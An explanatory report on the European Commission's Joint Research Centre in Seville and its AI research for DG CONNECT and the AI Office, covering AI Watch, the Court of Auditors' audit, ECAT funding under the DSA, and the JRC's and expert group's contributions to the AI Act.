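# The Joint Research Centre in Seville and EU policymaking on artificial intelligence

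## What is the JRC in Seville, and how did it come to work on AI for DG CONNECT?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the science department of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. It employs about 2,700 people at six sites in five countries. The Seville site, in southern Spain, does much of the JRC's research on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2018, the JRC has done a good deal of that research with or for DG CONNECT (also written DG CNECT), the Commission department for digital policy.

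### Who does what in the Commission

The JRC and DG CONNECT are both directorates-general, the Commission's name for its departments. DG CONNECT's officials draft the Commission's proposals for digital laws. Each proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments. Both bodies can amend the proposal before they pass or reject it. Once a law is in force, DG CONNECT enforces the parts that fall to the Commission. For example, the Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms.

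The JRC's researchers supply data, methods and technical advice, but the JRC cannot propose a law or fine a company. It prints a disclaimer in its reports to separate its advice from policymaking. *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*, for example, says that the scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission". DG CONNECT's officials may build on such a report or ignore it.

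The Commission set up the European AI Office in 2024 as part of DG CONNECT, mainly to implement the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. National authorities supervise most AI systems under the Act, while the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk, which means large-scale risk from the most capable or most widely used general-purpose models.

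### From a foresight institute to a JRC site

The JRC came to Seville in 1994. On 15 April, Antonio Ruberti, the European commissioner for research, and Elias Fereres, Spain's secretary of state for universities and research, signed an agreement to set up the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS) in the Cartuja Technology Park, as CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, reported. "Prospective" here means forward-looking. The institute's staff moved to Seville in the last quarter of 1994 from Ispra in northern Italy, where the JRC has many of its laboratories.

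According to CORDIS's *Institute for Prospective Technological Studies annual report 1994*, the institute had two main tasks: to monitor new developments in science and technology through a network of observers, and to write strategic analyses for clients, including the Commission and the European Parliament. The whole JRC was doing more work on request at the time. According to the Joint Research Centre's *JRC 1994*, requests from the Commission's policy departments accounted for almost a quarter of the JRC's work that year. The share was higher in Seville, where the institute worked "mainly, at the request of other Directorates General", according to WBC-RTI.info's *EC Joint Research Centre*, an entry in a directory of research bodies. DG CONNECT's later requests for research on AI therefore followed a pattern more than twenty years old.

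On 16 January 1996 the European Commission made the JRC an independent directorate-general, so that its managers could run it with some autonomy. In 2016 the JRC reorganised itself by subject and gave up its institutes. The IPTS became the JRC-Seville site, as the European Commission's *Environmental statement 2020 2019 results. Annex E, JRC-Seville* (2021) records. The JRC also drew up a strategy for its next 15 years in 2016, according to its *JRC Annual Report 2016*. Since the reorganisation, a research directorate can have staff in several cities, and "Seville" refers to a place rather than a research body with its own programme.

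The site's units include one on algorithmic transparency and one on the digital economy. In 2023, the JRC also opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) there to give technical support for enforcing the DSA. The site is due to move into a new building. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and several Spanish ministers attended the laying of its foundation stone in 2025, according to La Moncloa's *Montero defends scientific backing for EU policies* (2025).

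HUMAINT, the Seville team that studies human behaviour and machine intelligence, started in 2018. According to a European Commission timeline of its AI work, the team originated in the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies. Its researchers set out to understand how algorithms affect society and to give EU policy a scientific basis, especially on fairness, diversity and transparency. HUMAINT thus began as the JRC's own research project, while AI Watch, the monitoring service that started the same year, was a joint project with DG CONNECT from the start.

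The JRC also works on AI at Ispra, where its cybersecurity specialists study how secure and robust AI systems are. Other sites have little to do with AI. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC sites across Europe* lists nuclear safety and security as the core of the work at Karlsruhe in Germany, and energy, nuclear safety, mobility and climate as the focus at Petten in the Netherlands. For many projects, published sources do not establish which site did the work. The European Commission's *AI Watch*, the project's web page, credits the service to "the JRC" and DG CONNECT without naming a site, so AI Watch should not be attributed entirely to Seville.

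### AI Watch, 2018 to 2022

AI became a matter for the whole Commission in October 2017, when EU leaders in the European Council asked it for a European approach to the technology. The Commission proposed a strategy in April 2018 and adopted a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence that December. The plan contained 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states. It also set a target of a total of €20 billion in public and private AI investment across the EU for 2018 to 2020, and €20 billion a year over the following decade.

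Nobody had the figures to tell whether the EU was meeting such targets. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, did not start collecting data on how many businesses use AI until 2021. The plan therefore provided for AI Watch, a Commission "knowledge service" that the JRC and DG CONNECT were to develop together. Its mandate was to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. The JRC took this to cover the EU's industrial, technological and research capacity, the member states' policies, the uptake and technical development of AI, and its impact on growth, jobs, education and society.

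The most regular part of the work was tracking national AI strategies. The 2018 plan encouraged every member state to adopt one, and between 2020 and 2022 the JRC published three reports that tracked and compared them. In 2022 it also published a survey of how public administrations across Europe used AI. The AI Watch Index collected indicators under five headings, including industry, research and what the JRC called societal aspects.

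The investment estimates mattered most for the plan's targets, and they depended heavily on what the researchers chose to count. The researchers treated AI as a general-purpose technology, which benefits firms only when they also spend on things that support its use. They therefore counted spending on skills, data, product design and "organisational capital", roughly the cost of reorganising a firm to use the technology, as well as the direct cost of developing and adopting AI. An earlier report, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* estimate for 2019, put EU investment that year at €7.9 billion to €9 billion, 39% more than in 2018. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, put the figure for 2020 at €12.7 billion to €16 billion, after growth of 20–28% in 2020 and 43–51% in 2019.

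The 2020 figures imply a total of roughly €10.6 billion to €12.5 billion for 2019, over a third more than the JRC first estimated for that year. Revisions are normal in work of this kind, and the later figures put the EU comfortably above its target for 2018 to 2020. But because the estimates can change this much between editions, they are better evidence of the trend than of the amount in any given year.

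In principle, the JRC supplied methods and data to DG CONNECT, the policy department that needed them. The division was less clear in practice, since the same report, by Evas and colleagues, had six authors, three of whom worked at DG CONNECT. The JRC had promised that AI Watch would provide "an independent assessment" of AI's impacts and benefits. Figures that DG CONNECT officials helped to produce are not an outside check on its policy, though they may well be sound.

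AI Watch stopped in 2022. Its interactive dashboards, one on the general AI landscape and one on investment, were still online in May 2026, with a warning that the figures had not been updated since 2020. The Commission now refers readers to the Scientific AI Hub, a JRC website, as the successor. The European Commission's *Scientific AI Hub* describes teams that track the use of AI in science, healthcare, public administration and other sectors, assess risks and opportunities, and develop methods and good practice for trustworthy adoption. It does not list checking national strategies and investment against an EU plan, the job for which the Commission created AI Watch.

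### The Court of Auditors on AI Watch

The most thorough outside examination of this monitoring is *L'UE face au défi de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) by the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances. The report, published in English as Special Report 08/2024, covers the Commission's support for AI investment and innovation between 2018 and 2023, and discusses AI Watch as one part of this. The Court's staff reviewed internal Commission documents, interviewed officials at bodies including DG CONNECT and the JRC, and surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, 20 of which replied.

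The auditors found that the Commission had difficulty collecting data throughout its AI plans, although it had created AI Watch to solve this problem. The Commission had intended to define and regularly update a set of benchmarks and performance indicators, covering such things as investment, start-ups, jobs and patents, but never did. The JRC produced only one edition of the AI index, in 2022. It had been assigned to provide methods and data only for 2019 to 2021, so the Commission had nothing comparable for 2022 or 2023, when generative AI spread rapidly.

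The auditors complained that neither the Commission nor the expert group of member-state officials had drawn good practices or recommendations from the JRC's three reports on national strategies. For example, no one followed up the 2022 report's finding of a partial mismatch between the seven priority sectors in the EU's revised plan of 2021 and the sectors that national governments had chosen. No report appeared in 2023 because the Commission had ended the exercise.

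Most of this criticism applies to those who commissioned the work. The auditors did not fault the JRC's methods, and they relied on its results themselves. They used the 2022 investment report to calculate their best-known finding, that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. In its press release, the European Court of Auditors called the monitoring of investment "not systematic". Through AI Watch, the JRC had shown that it could produce the numbers, but the Commission had no standing arrangement to keep producing them and no one with the duty to act on them.

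The auditors come closer to criticising the JRC directly in a passage on duplicated research. They found that no EU body was responsible for coordinating the planning, implementation or evaluation of AI projects, and gave the example of three taxonomies, or classifications of AI's types and fields. One came from a project under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme of the time, one from the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, and one from the JRC, which published its version in 2020 and revised it in 2021. The EU had paid for all three "without there being any coordination between them", in the English wording quoted in Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The auditors did not estimate how much money was lost or compare the quality of the three. The JRC's taxonomy had a practical use of its own, because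 it came with a list of keywords for identifying AI research, but that does not justify three teams working without knowledge of one another.

In its reply, published with the audit, the European Commission pointed out that AI Watch had monitored the Coordinated Plan from the beginning, in particular the adoption of national strategies. It cited the 23 strategies that member states had adopted as evidence of the plan's success, although the auditors had noted that five governments published theirs before the plan existed. The Commission also announced that it had begun developing a new monitoring framework with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2023, covering national strategies, public and private investment, and the uptake of AI. The framework was meant to build on AI Watch and reduce paperwork for member states.

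This defence is only partly convincing. The auditors had never denied that AI Watch did monitoring. They objected that the data stopped and that nobody followed up the reports, and the fact that a framework was still under development in 2024 tends to confirm that gap. On coordination, the Commission cited its internal procedures under Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, and a partnership with industry and researchers, but did not mention the taxonomies.

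The Commission accepted the recommendations to reassess its investment targets and to monitor the plan regularly from 2025. It refused to agree national investment targets with the member states because it thought these could fragment European efforts and lead governments to duplicate work in popular areas. It also refused to label AI spending across the whole EU budget or to set performance indicators specific to AI, both of which it considered too burdensome for the benefit. In October 2024, *EU countries see gap in European Commission’s monitoring of AI innovation policies* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Council was about to adopt conclusions in response to the audit. In the draft, the governments pointed out that the Commission did not monitor how AI innovation policies were carried out across the EU.

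## How is the JRC's work for DG CONNECT and the AI Office commissioned, paid for and staffed?

Much of the JRC's policy work depends on requests from the Commission. AI Watch, for example, lasted only as long as the Commission kept asking for it. A department such as DG CONNECT can get research from the JRC in two main ways. It can ask the JRC to add a subject to its work programme, in which case the JRC pays for the research from its own budget, or it can sign an agreement with the JRC for a defined piece of work and pay for it itself.

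### The research budget and the work programme

The JRC gets most of its money from the EU's research programmes, currently Horizon Europe and the programme of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). These programmes fund "indirect actions", which are projects at universities, research centres and companies, and "direct actions", which the Commission's own researchers carry out at the JRC. The money for direct actions is the JRC's core funding and does not depend on any one client.

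The JRC also earns money from customers, who now include other Commission departments, industry and regional authorities. In April 1994 the Council called for it to obtain more of its work through competitive bidding, according to CORDIS's *Report on the JRC's progress towards a more competitive approach*. 1995 was the first year in which it did competitive work alongside its institutional work, according to CORDIS's *JRC Annual Report 1995*.

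Published figures for the JRC's total budget differ. *Interim evaluation of the activities of the Joint Research Centre* (Heuer, Florea and colleagues, 2023) puts it at around €400 million a year, or 2.3% of Horizon Europe's annual budget plus almost 40% of Euratom's. A panel of nine outside experts, led by Rolf-Dieter Heuer, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, wrote the evaluation, which EU law requires. The JRC's own *JRC Highlights Report 2024* puts the budget at about €600 million. The higher figure probably covers more, since the report also lists funds from a third source, a programme for decommissioning nuclear sites and managing their waste. Neither total shows how much the JRC spends on AI or receives from DG CONNECT.

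The JRC draws up its work programme after meeting the policy departments in groups and asking what they will need in the coming years. The Commission then adopts the programme by formal decision. The current one runs from 2025 to 2027 and has 25 research portfolios, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts JRC work programme 2025-27*, down from 33 in the 2023-24 programme. Each portfolio brings together researchers from different fields to work on one subject. The JRC classifies the "artificial intelligence and data" portfolio as serving six of the Commission's seven political priorities, so DG CONNECT has to share it with other departments.

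National governments have a say through the Board of Governors. Each country nominates a member, and the Commission makes the appointments. *The Joint Research Centre* (Bellan, 2024) reported that the board had 39 members. The board advises the JRC's director-general and the Commission on strategy and on scientific, technical and financial management, but it does not commission research.

Heuer and colleagues thought that the early meetings with policy departments had made the JRC's work more relevant, but they were less happy with how the JRC chose between requests. The list of urgent topics kept growing, they wrote, and "it remains unclear who sets priorities". A panel that evaluated the JRC in 2022 had made a similar observation and asked for criteria for taking on and dropping subjects. Heuer and colleagues added that before the JRC accepts a new topic, someone should map what the member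 states and others are already doing. Such a check could prevent waste like the three uncoordinated AI taxonomies that the Court of Auditors found.

### Agreements between departments

When DG CONNECT wants work that the JRC's work programme does not cover, or more work than the programme provides for, it usually uses an administrative arrangement. This is a written agreement by which one Commission department pays or assigns the JRC to do defined work. A service-level agreement is similar but covers a continuing service, such as IT support, to an agreed standard. Because DG CONNECT and the JRC both belong to the Commission, DG CONNECT does not need to hold the public tender that hiring a consultancy would require.

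The best-documented examples concern the DSA, because that law obliges the Commission to publish what it spends on supervising the largest platforms. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), DG CONNECT had signed three "administrative agreements" for this work in 2024:

- €7 million to the JRC for ECAT
- €3.14 million to the Directorate-General for Digital Services for IT and cloud computing
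- €0.32 million to the Directorate-General for Competition for IT and case management

The entry for ECAT describes the work as "technical and scientific support in investigations and enforcement policies". It does not list tasks, deadlines or staff. The agreement also covers only the DSA, so it does not show the terms on which the JRC works on the AI Act.

### ECAT and the money from platforms

According to Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), only the Commission can enforce the DSA's systemic risk duties for very large online platforms and search engines, and ECAT works closely with DG CONNECT on this task. These services have more than 45 million users a month in the EU. The DSA requires them to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, for example by amplifying illegal content.

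ECAT has staff in Seville, Ispra and Brussels. The Joint Research Centre described their work in a March 2026 vacancy notice for a data scientist. They design experiments to measure the risks on a platform and to check whether its countermeasures work. They develop tools for auditing algorithms, and request and analyse technical information from the companies, including data sets and risk assessments. They also take part directly in investigations and produce evidence that the Commission could use in a formal infringement case. DG CONNECT's legal and policy experts work on the same cases.

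The platforms pay for most of this supervision. Article 43 of the DSA requires the Commission to charge each provider an annual fee of at most 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit in the previous year, according to Kroet's *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*. The Commission estimates its costs and collects the money a year ahead, so the 2023 fees paid for the 2024 work. If it collects too much or too little, it adjusts a later year's estimate. The fees cover only certain tasks, chiefly supervising the largest services, and the general EU budget pays for the rest of the Commission's work on the DSA.

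*Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (European Commission, 2026) contains the Commission's accounts for 2025. The table compares them with those for 2024. A full-time equivalent is the working time of one person employed full-time for a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All DSA costs | €50.1 million | €46.1 million |
| Costs that the fees cover | €45.8 million | €42.6 million |
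| Staff costs within these | €12.6 million | €21.2 million |
| Payment for ECAT | €7 million | €1 million |
| Staff on fee-funded tasks (full-time equivalents) | about 81 | about 138 |
| Contract agents among them | about 43 | about 92 |
| New recruits for DSA work | 51 | 80 |
| Fees charged for the following year | €58.2 million | €54.8 million |

Readers cannot work out from the fee reports how many people work at ECAT, because the Commission breaks down full-time equivalents by type of contract but not by department. It does say where new recruits went, and none went to the JRC. In 2024, 50 joined DG CONNECT and one joined the Legal Service. In 2025, 54 joined DG CONNECT and 26 went to the Commission's offices in the member states.

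The Commission also does not explain why the payment for ECAT fell from €7 million to €1 million. At its average staff costs for each year, €7 million would pay for about 60 contract agents and €1 million for about eight. The smaller sum is unlikely to be the full cost of a centre with staff in three cities. The Commission may have counted some of ECAT's researchers under general staff costs instead, where the number of contract agents more than doubled, but DG CONNECT's own hiring could explain that increase equally well. The Commission also moved ECAT from administrative agreements to a different heading, "supervisory capacity-building", which makes the two years harder to compare. The fall is therefore not good evidence that the Commission cut ECAT's work.

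Companies are also challenging the fees. Meta, TikTok and Google had five cases pending in March 2025. A year later there were eleven, and Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined the challengers. Slow recruitment and lower operating costs left the Commission with a surplus of €15.7 million in fee income for 2025.

### What the AI Office's founding decision provides

The European Commission set up the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), before the AI Act became law. Article 3 tasks the Office with developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose AI models. Article 5 requires it to work with other Commission departments, "notably with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency" (ECAT), on evaluating and testing general-purpose AI models and systems.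 ECAT is the only Commission service the article names. This gave ECAT a formal place in the EU's oversight of AI models less than a year after it opened as a centre for platform supervision.

Article 8 deals with resources, and it mentions neither ECAT nor the JRC:

- The Office's officials come from DG CONNECT, which can use people already assigned to the work or move them from other teams.
- The Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, pays for "external statutory staff", a category that includes contract agents. The money comes from the programme's budget for administrative support.
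- The programme's budget for AI covers the Office's operating costs.

The decision therefore names ECAT as a partner without providing any money or posts for the partnership. Platform fees are not an obvious substitute, because the DSA limits them to listed supervisory tasks, and the Commission counts only the working time its staff spend on those tasks. If ECAT tests a model for the AI Office under the AI Act, the money has to come from elsewhere. The JRC's research budget or a separate arrangement with DG CONNECT could cover the cost, but the decision does not specify which.

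In practice the two kinds of work overlap, and one researcher could work on both laws. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) advertised a post supporting EU AI policies in the algorithmic transparency unit in Seville. The work included auditing AI systems and "red-teaming" them, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. The JRC wanted a candidate who knew both general-purpose models and the recommender systems that platforms use, and who could study the protection of minors, a major subject of DSA enforcement.

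### Secondments, recruitment and the AI Office's own staff

The AI Office has also hired its own technical staff. It advertised for technology specialists and administrative assistants in March 2024, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024), and for legal and policy officers that December. The December recruits could join any of five units: AI excellence and robotics, regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation and policy coordination, or "AI for societal good".

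Some staff come on secondment, a temporary posting after which they normally return to their employer. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2024) offered one such post at the AI Office in Brussels, initially for one year. The post was open to candidates from the member states, so a national expert in the Office is seconded by an employer in a member state, not by the JRC.

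Secondment lets the JRC and DG CONNECT share a specialist for a while. If DG CONNECT recruits a JRC researcher instead, it gains someone who knows the research, and the JRC has to find a replacement. A former ECAT researcher who now works at DG CONNECT is therefore evidence of close ties between the two departments, but does not represent the JRC there.

### Can an in-house science service be independent?

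Researchers have an incentive to please a department that pays for their work. DG CONNECT decides which questions to pay for, and it can hire others if it dislikes the answers. In 2024 it spent €13.9 million of the platform fees on ten service contracts for technical and other support, about twice what it paid for ECAT. In 2025 it had a €5 million agreement with the EU's intellectual property office, five times the payment for ECAT.

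The JRC as a whole is less exposed to this pressure than a consultancy, because the research programmes provide most of its income. It can also start work that no client has requested, as it did with HUMAINT in 2018. Heuer and colleagues urged it to keep room for such "blue sky" research, though mainly to encourage new ideas and attract good scientists.

Core funding protects the JRC's independence from DG CONNECT as a customer, but not from the Commission as a whole, which adopts its work programme and to whose members it reports. Heuer and colleagues count independence and neutrality among the JRC's strengths, and this is most convincing with regard to companies and national governments. Even the platforms that pay the supervisory fee have no contract with ECAT and cannot choose what it examines.

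The panel's evidence came largely from the JRC and its clients. The panel received 60 case studies of the JRC's impact, on which the client departments had given feedback. It also interviewed three members of the Board of Governors and eight people from other Commission departments and the Committee of the Regions, an EU advisory body. Its favourable verdict is good evidence that officials find the JRC's work useful, but it cannot show whether researchers have ever softened or held back a result that a client would have disliked.

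The main argument for doing the research in-house is access. A company is more likely to give details of its algorithms to Commission staff, who have a legal duty of confidentiality, than to a university team that wants to publish. Officials can also show a JRC researcher a draft law while there is still time to change it. The drawback is that nobody outside the Commission can check advice on a confidential draft or find out whether officials took it.

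Continuity is a weaker argument for using the JRC than it seems, even though a permanent institute can keep data and expertise for decades. AI Watch closed after four years. Contract agents supplied two thirds of the fee-funded staff time on the DSA in 2025, and both of the JRC vacancies of March 2026 were for contract agents.

Some concerns about independence would be easy to address. Heuer and colleagues asked the JRC to be open about gaps and uncertainties in its evidence, and to ensure that a lack of resources does not bias its advice towards particular disciplines. The Commission could also publish the tasks in its agreements with the JRC alongside the sums, so outsiders could compare what DG CONNECT asked for with what the JRC published.

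## What did the JRC contribute to the AI Act, compared with the High-Level Expert Group?

While the JRC was setting up AI Watch, DG CONNECT was recruiting advisers from outside the Commission for the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which worked from June 2018 to July 2020. The Commission took most of the requirements in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act from the group's ethics guidelines. The JRC says it advised on the Act both before the proposal and during the negotiations, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. The JRC's influence is harder to trace, because outsiders cannot see its advice on confidential drafts.

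### The expert group and its mandate

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for a group of up to 30 people, but the Commission appointed 52, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* reported that the Commission chose them from 500 applicants and that they included employees of Google, IBM, BMW and Bosch. Academics, trade unions, consumer organisations and digital rights groups also had seats. Members received travel and subsistence expenses but no pay.

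The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote its own opinions, but DG CONNECT controlled how it worked. Under the group's rules of procedure, it acted at DG CONNECT's request. DG CONNECT convened the meetings, appointed the chairs of the two working groups and provided the secretariat, which drafted the agendas and minutes. The group's tasks included helping the Commission prepare legislative proposals, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Under the call for applications, however, nothing the group produced would bind the Commission.

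The European Commission lists four main outputs:

- *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019
- 33 recommendations on policy and investment, published in June 2019
- a checklist, published in July 2020, with which developers can assess their own systems against the guidelines
- a paper of July 2020 on applying the recommendations in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing

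The group also published a definition of AI to accompany the guidelines.

### How the seven requirements reached the AI Act

The ethics guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group revised the guidelines after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft, and the Commission welcomed them in April 2019. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document on policy options. It proposed legal requirements for "high-risk" AI, meaning uses that could seriously harm people's safety or rights. The 2021 proposal turned these legal requirements into draft law. The table matches each of the group's seven requirements with the closest equivalent in the later texts.

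| AI HLEG guidelines, 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal for the AI Act, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data, record-keeping | Data and data governance |
| Transparency | Information for users | Technical documentation, logs, information for users |
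| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Checks of the data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Voluntary codes of conduct only |
| Accountability | No separate requirement | No separate requirement, but providers need an "accountability framework" |

The High-Level Expert Group's voluntary guidelines set requirements for all AI. The AI Act proposal made those requirements binding, but only for high-risk systems.

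EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted five of the expert group's seven requirements in the proposal. It quoted a Commission footnote that called environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act". The footnote explains only one of the two omissions, since the guidelines treat societal and environmental well-being as a single requirement. The table shows that accountability did not disappear entirely. The JRC acknowledges the expert group's contribution on the AI Watch website, which describes the Act's approach as based on "a subset of these seven requirements". Recital 27 of the final Act names the group and lists all seven as non-binding principles.

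The group can claim less credit for the idea of regulating AI according to risk. It advocated this in June 2019, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported, but Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a system with five levels of risk the same year, and the Council called for a risk-based approach in June 2020.

### Industry members and the red lines

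Critics of the expert group mainly objected to its membership. EUobserver counted 56 members: 26 from business, 21 from academia, six from civil society and three from public agencies. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that the final group had 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. EUobserver may have included members who left and their replacements. Industry had 46% of the seats on either count.

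EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Internal documents showed that the Commission had originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer company representatives.

The most serious allegation is that industry members used their position to remove "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should prohibit. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, led the group's work on them. He told EUobserver that the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, had instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed in. The guidelines instead discussed "critical concerns". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, described the group's later recommendations on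 regulation as "rather watered-down".

Breton replied that the group's work went well beyond ethics and that it needed companies of different types and sizes, from different sectors. He did not explain why companies needed almost half the seats. He added that the Commission had checked the declarations of interests of experts who sat in a personal capacity, but outsiders could not verify this because the Commission refused to release the declarations. Two academics whose funding EUobserver had questioned, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, denied that it had affected their advice.

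The industry members did not keep bans out of the law. The 2021 proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities, certain kinds of harmful manipulation and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The Commission listed the lack of "clear red lines" for companies among its reasons for legislating. Metzinger's account is therefore good evidence that industry put pressure on the group's text, but weak evidence that this pressure shaped the Act.

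### What the JRC says about its own role

In its timeline of AI policy, the European Commission credits the JRC with "an instrumental role" in informing the AI Act's terminology and risk classification. Knowledge4Policy's *Transparency & oversight*, a page of the JRC's Scientific AI Hub, makes the more modest claim that JRC teams advised on definitions, cybersecurity, liability and standards throughout the process. The work on liability included a 2022 paper on the burden of proof, which fed into a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

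The Joint Research Centre's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) states that researchers helped policymakers define "AI system", "general-purpose AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI", and clarified requirements on transparency and cybersecurity. It adds that they contributed expertise at "some of the most critical stages" of the talks between the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. None of these accounts identifies an article that the JRC's advice changed.

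In April 2026, the JRC published a short history of EU AI policy. *Unpacking the path to trust and excellence* (Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three phases: exploration, transition and maturation. Some of its nine authors took part in the events they describe. Emilia Gómez, for example, also co-wrote the JRC's 2020 report on defining AI. The law firm King & Spalding, writing for AI companies outside the EU, found little self-criticism in the history, though its *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) also quotes an admission by the JRC that "only implementation can answer empirical questions" such as how compliance costs fall on firms of different sizes. The history shows how the JRC sees its role, but it is not independent evidence of the JRC's influence.

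The claim about risk classification has the least public evidence behind it. The timeline includes no JRC study that proposed the Act's risk categories. JRC researchers contributed to a 2022 article on facial processing that is in the timeline, but that article applied categories the Commission had already proposed. The JRC may have given earlier advice in private.

### JRC research in the impact assessment

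The best public test of these claims is the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal. An impact assessment sets out the evidence for a new law and compares the options. The first four chapters of this one, on the background, the problems, the case for EU action and the objectives, cite three JRC works, all in footnotes:

- The 2020 report on defining AI supports the statement that the definition is "highly contested".
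- *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, the JRC's 2018 overview, appears as further reading on risks to human rights, after a study from an EU-funded research project.
- A 2021 report with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on AI in self-driving cars supports the point that a cyberattack can endanger people physically.

The Commission gives the expert group much more prominence than the JRC. It dates the start of the preparatory work to the group's creation in 2018 and describes the guidelines and the checklist in the main text of the introduction. As evidence for its analysis of the problems, it lists public consultations, positions of the Parliament and the European Council, the work of international organisations and "secondary literature", which is the only category that could include JRC research.

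For a fuller analysis of fundamental rights, the Commission refers readers to a supporting study by outside contractors, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu worked on it under a contract with DG CONNECT. EUobserver reported that Renda, one of the expert group's academics, had led a study for the Commission on the impact of the proposed regulation. This was probably the same study. If so, a member of the group contributed more to the published evidence for the Act than the JRC did.

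One footnote does support the JRC's account of close cooperation. In its April 2021 impact assessment, the Commission cited a "forthcoming update" of the JRC's report on defining AI and said that the update covered 37 policy and institutional documents. The JRC did not publish this second edition until 29 October, so the officials who wrote the assessment knew details of JRC research six months before the public did.

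### The definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system determines which products the Act covers, and the JRC had published more on this definition than on any other part of the Act. The definition's history runs from the expert group's 2019 text to the final Act.

The expert group defined AI systems as software, possibly combined with hardware, that people design to achieve a complex goal. Such a system collects data about its surroundings, interprets the data, reasons about or processes them, and decides on the best action. It can follow symbolic rules, such as "if the temperature is above 30 degrees, turn on the fan", or learn a numerical model from data. It can also adapt by analysing the effects of its earlier actions.

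In *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) kept the High-Level Expert Group's definition of AI word for word. They had compared 55 documents dating back to 1955: 29 from governments and other institutions, 23 from researchers and three from market analysts. Four features recurred: perceiving the environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving set goals. The researchers chose the expert group's definition as their starting point because they considered it the most comprehensive, although they also found it highly technical.

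They needed something more practical for AI Watch, which had to identify companies and research groups that worked on AI. They therefore added a taxonomy with two parts:

- The core areas were reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception.
- The "transversal" areas, which cut across these, were integration and interaction (including robotics and automated vehicles), AI services, and ethics and philosophy.

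The researchers then compiled a list of keywords for each area by extracting frequent terms from scientific journals and company descriptions, grouping them by topic with software, and asking specialists to check the results. This "operational definition" was deliberately broad, since a search for AI activity should include work such as philosophical writing about AI, which a product safety law has no reason to cover.

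Both DG CONNECT and the expert group had some input into the JRC's report. Samoili and colleagues thank two DG CONNECT officials for comments, and their panel of reviewers included Virginia Dignum, a member of the group.

The Commission's 2021 proposal took a different approach. Recital 6, in the version published by EU Monitor, called for a clear definition of "AI system". Article 3 defined it as software developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and able to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods; and statistical methods, including Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation.

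The wording about objectives and outputs closely follows the OECD's 2019 definition, which the Commission quoted in its impact assessment. The Commission kept the expert group's reference to software and its distinction between symbolic rules and learned models, but dropped its references to perception, choosing the best action, and adaptation.

The JRC's taxonomy and the annex both include machine learning, knowledge representation, search and optimisation. However, these are standard divisions of the field, and the JRC itself drew on the website of a scientific association and the programmes of AI conferences. The Commission left out the taxonomy's headings for perception, communication, robotics, services and ethics. The overlap is consistent with JRC influence, but would probably exist even if the JRC had had none.

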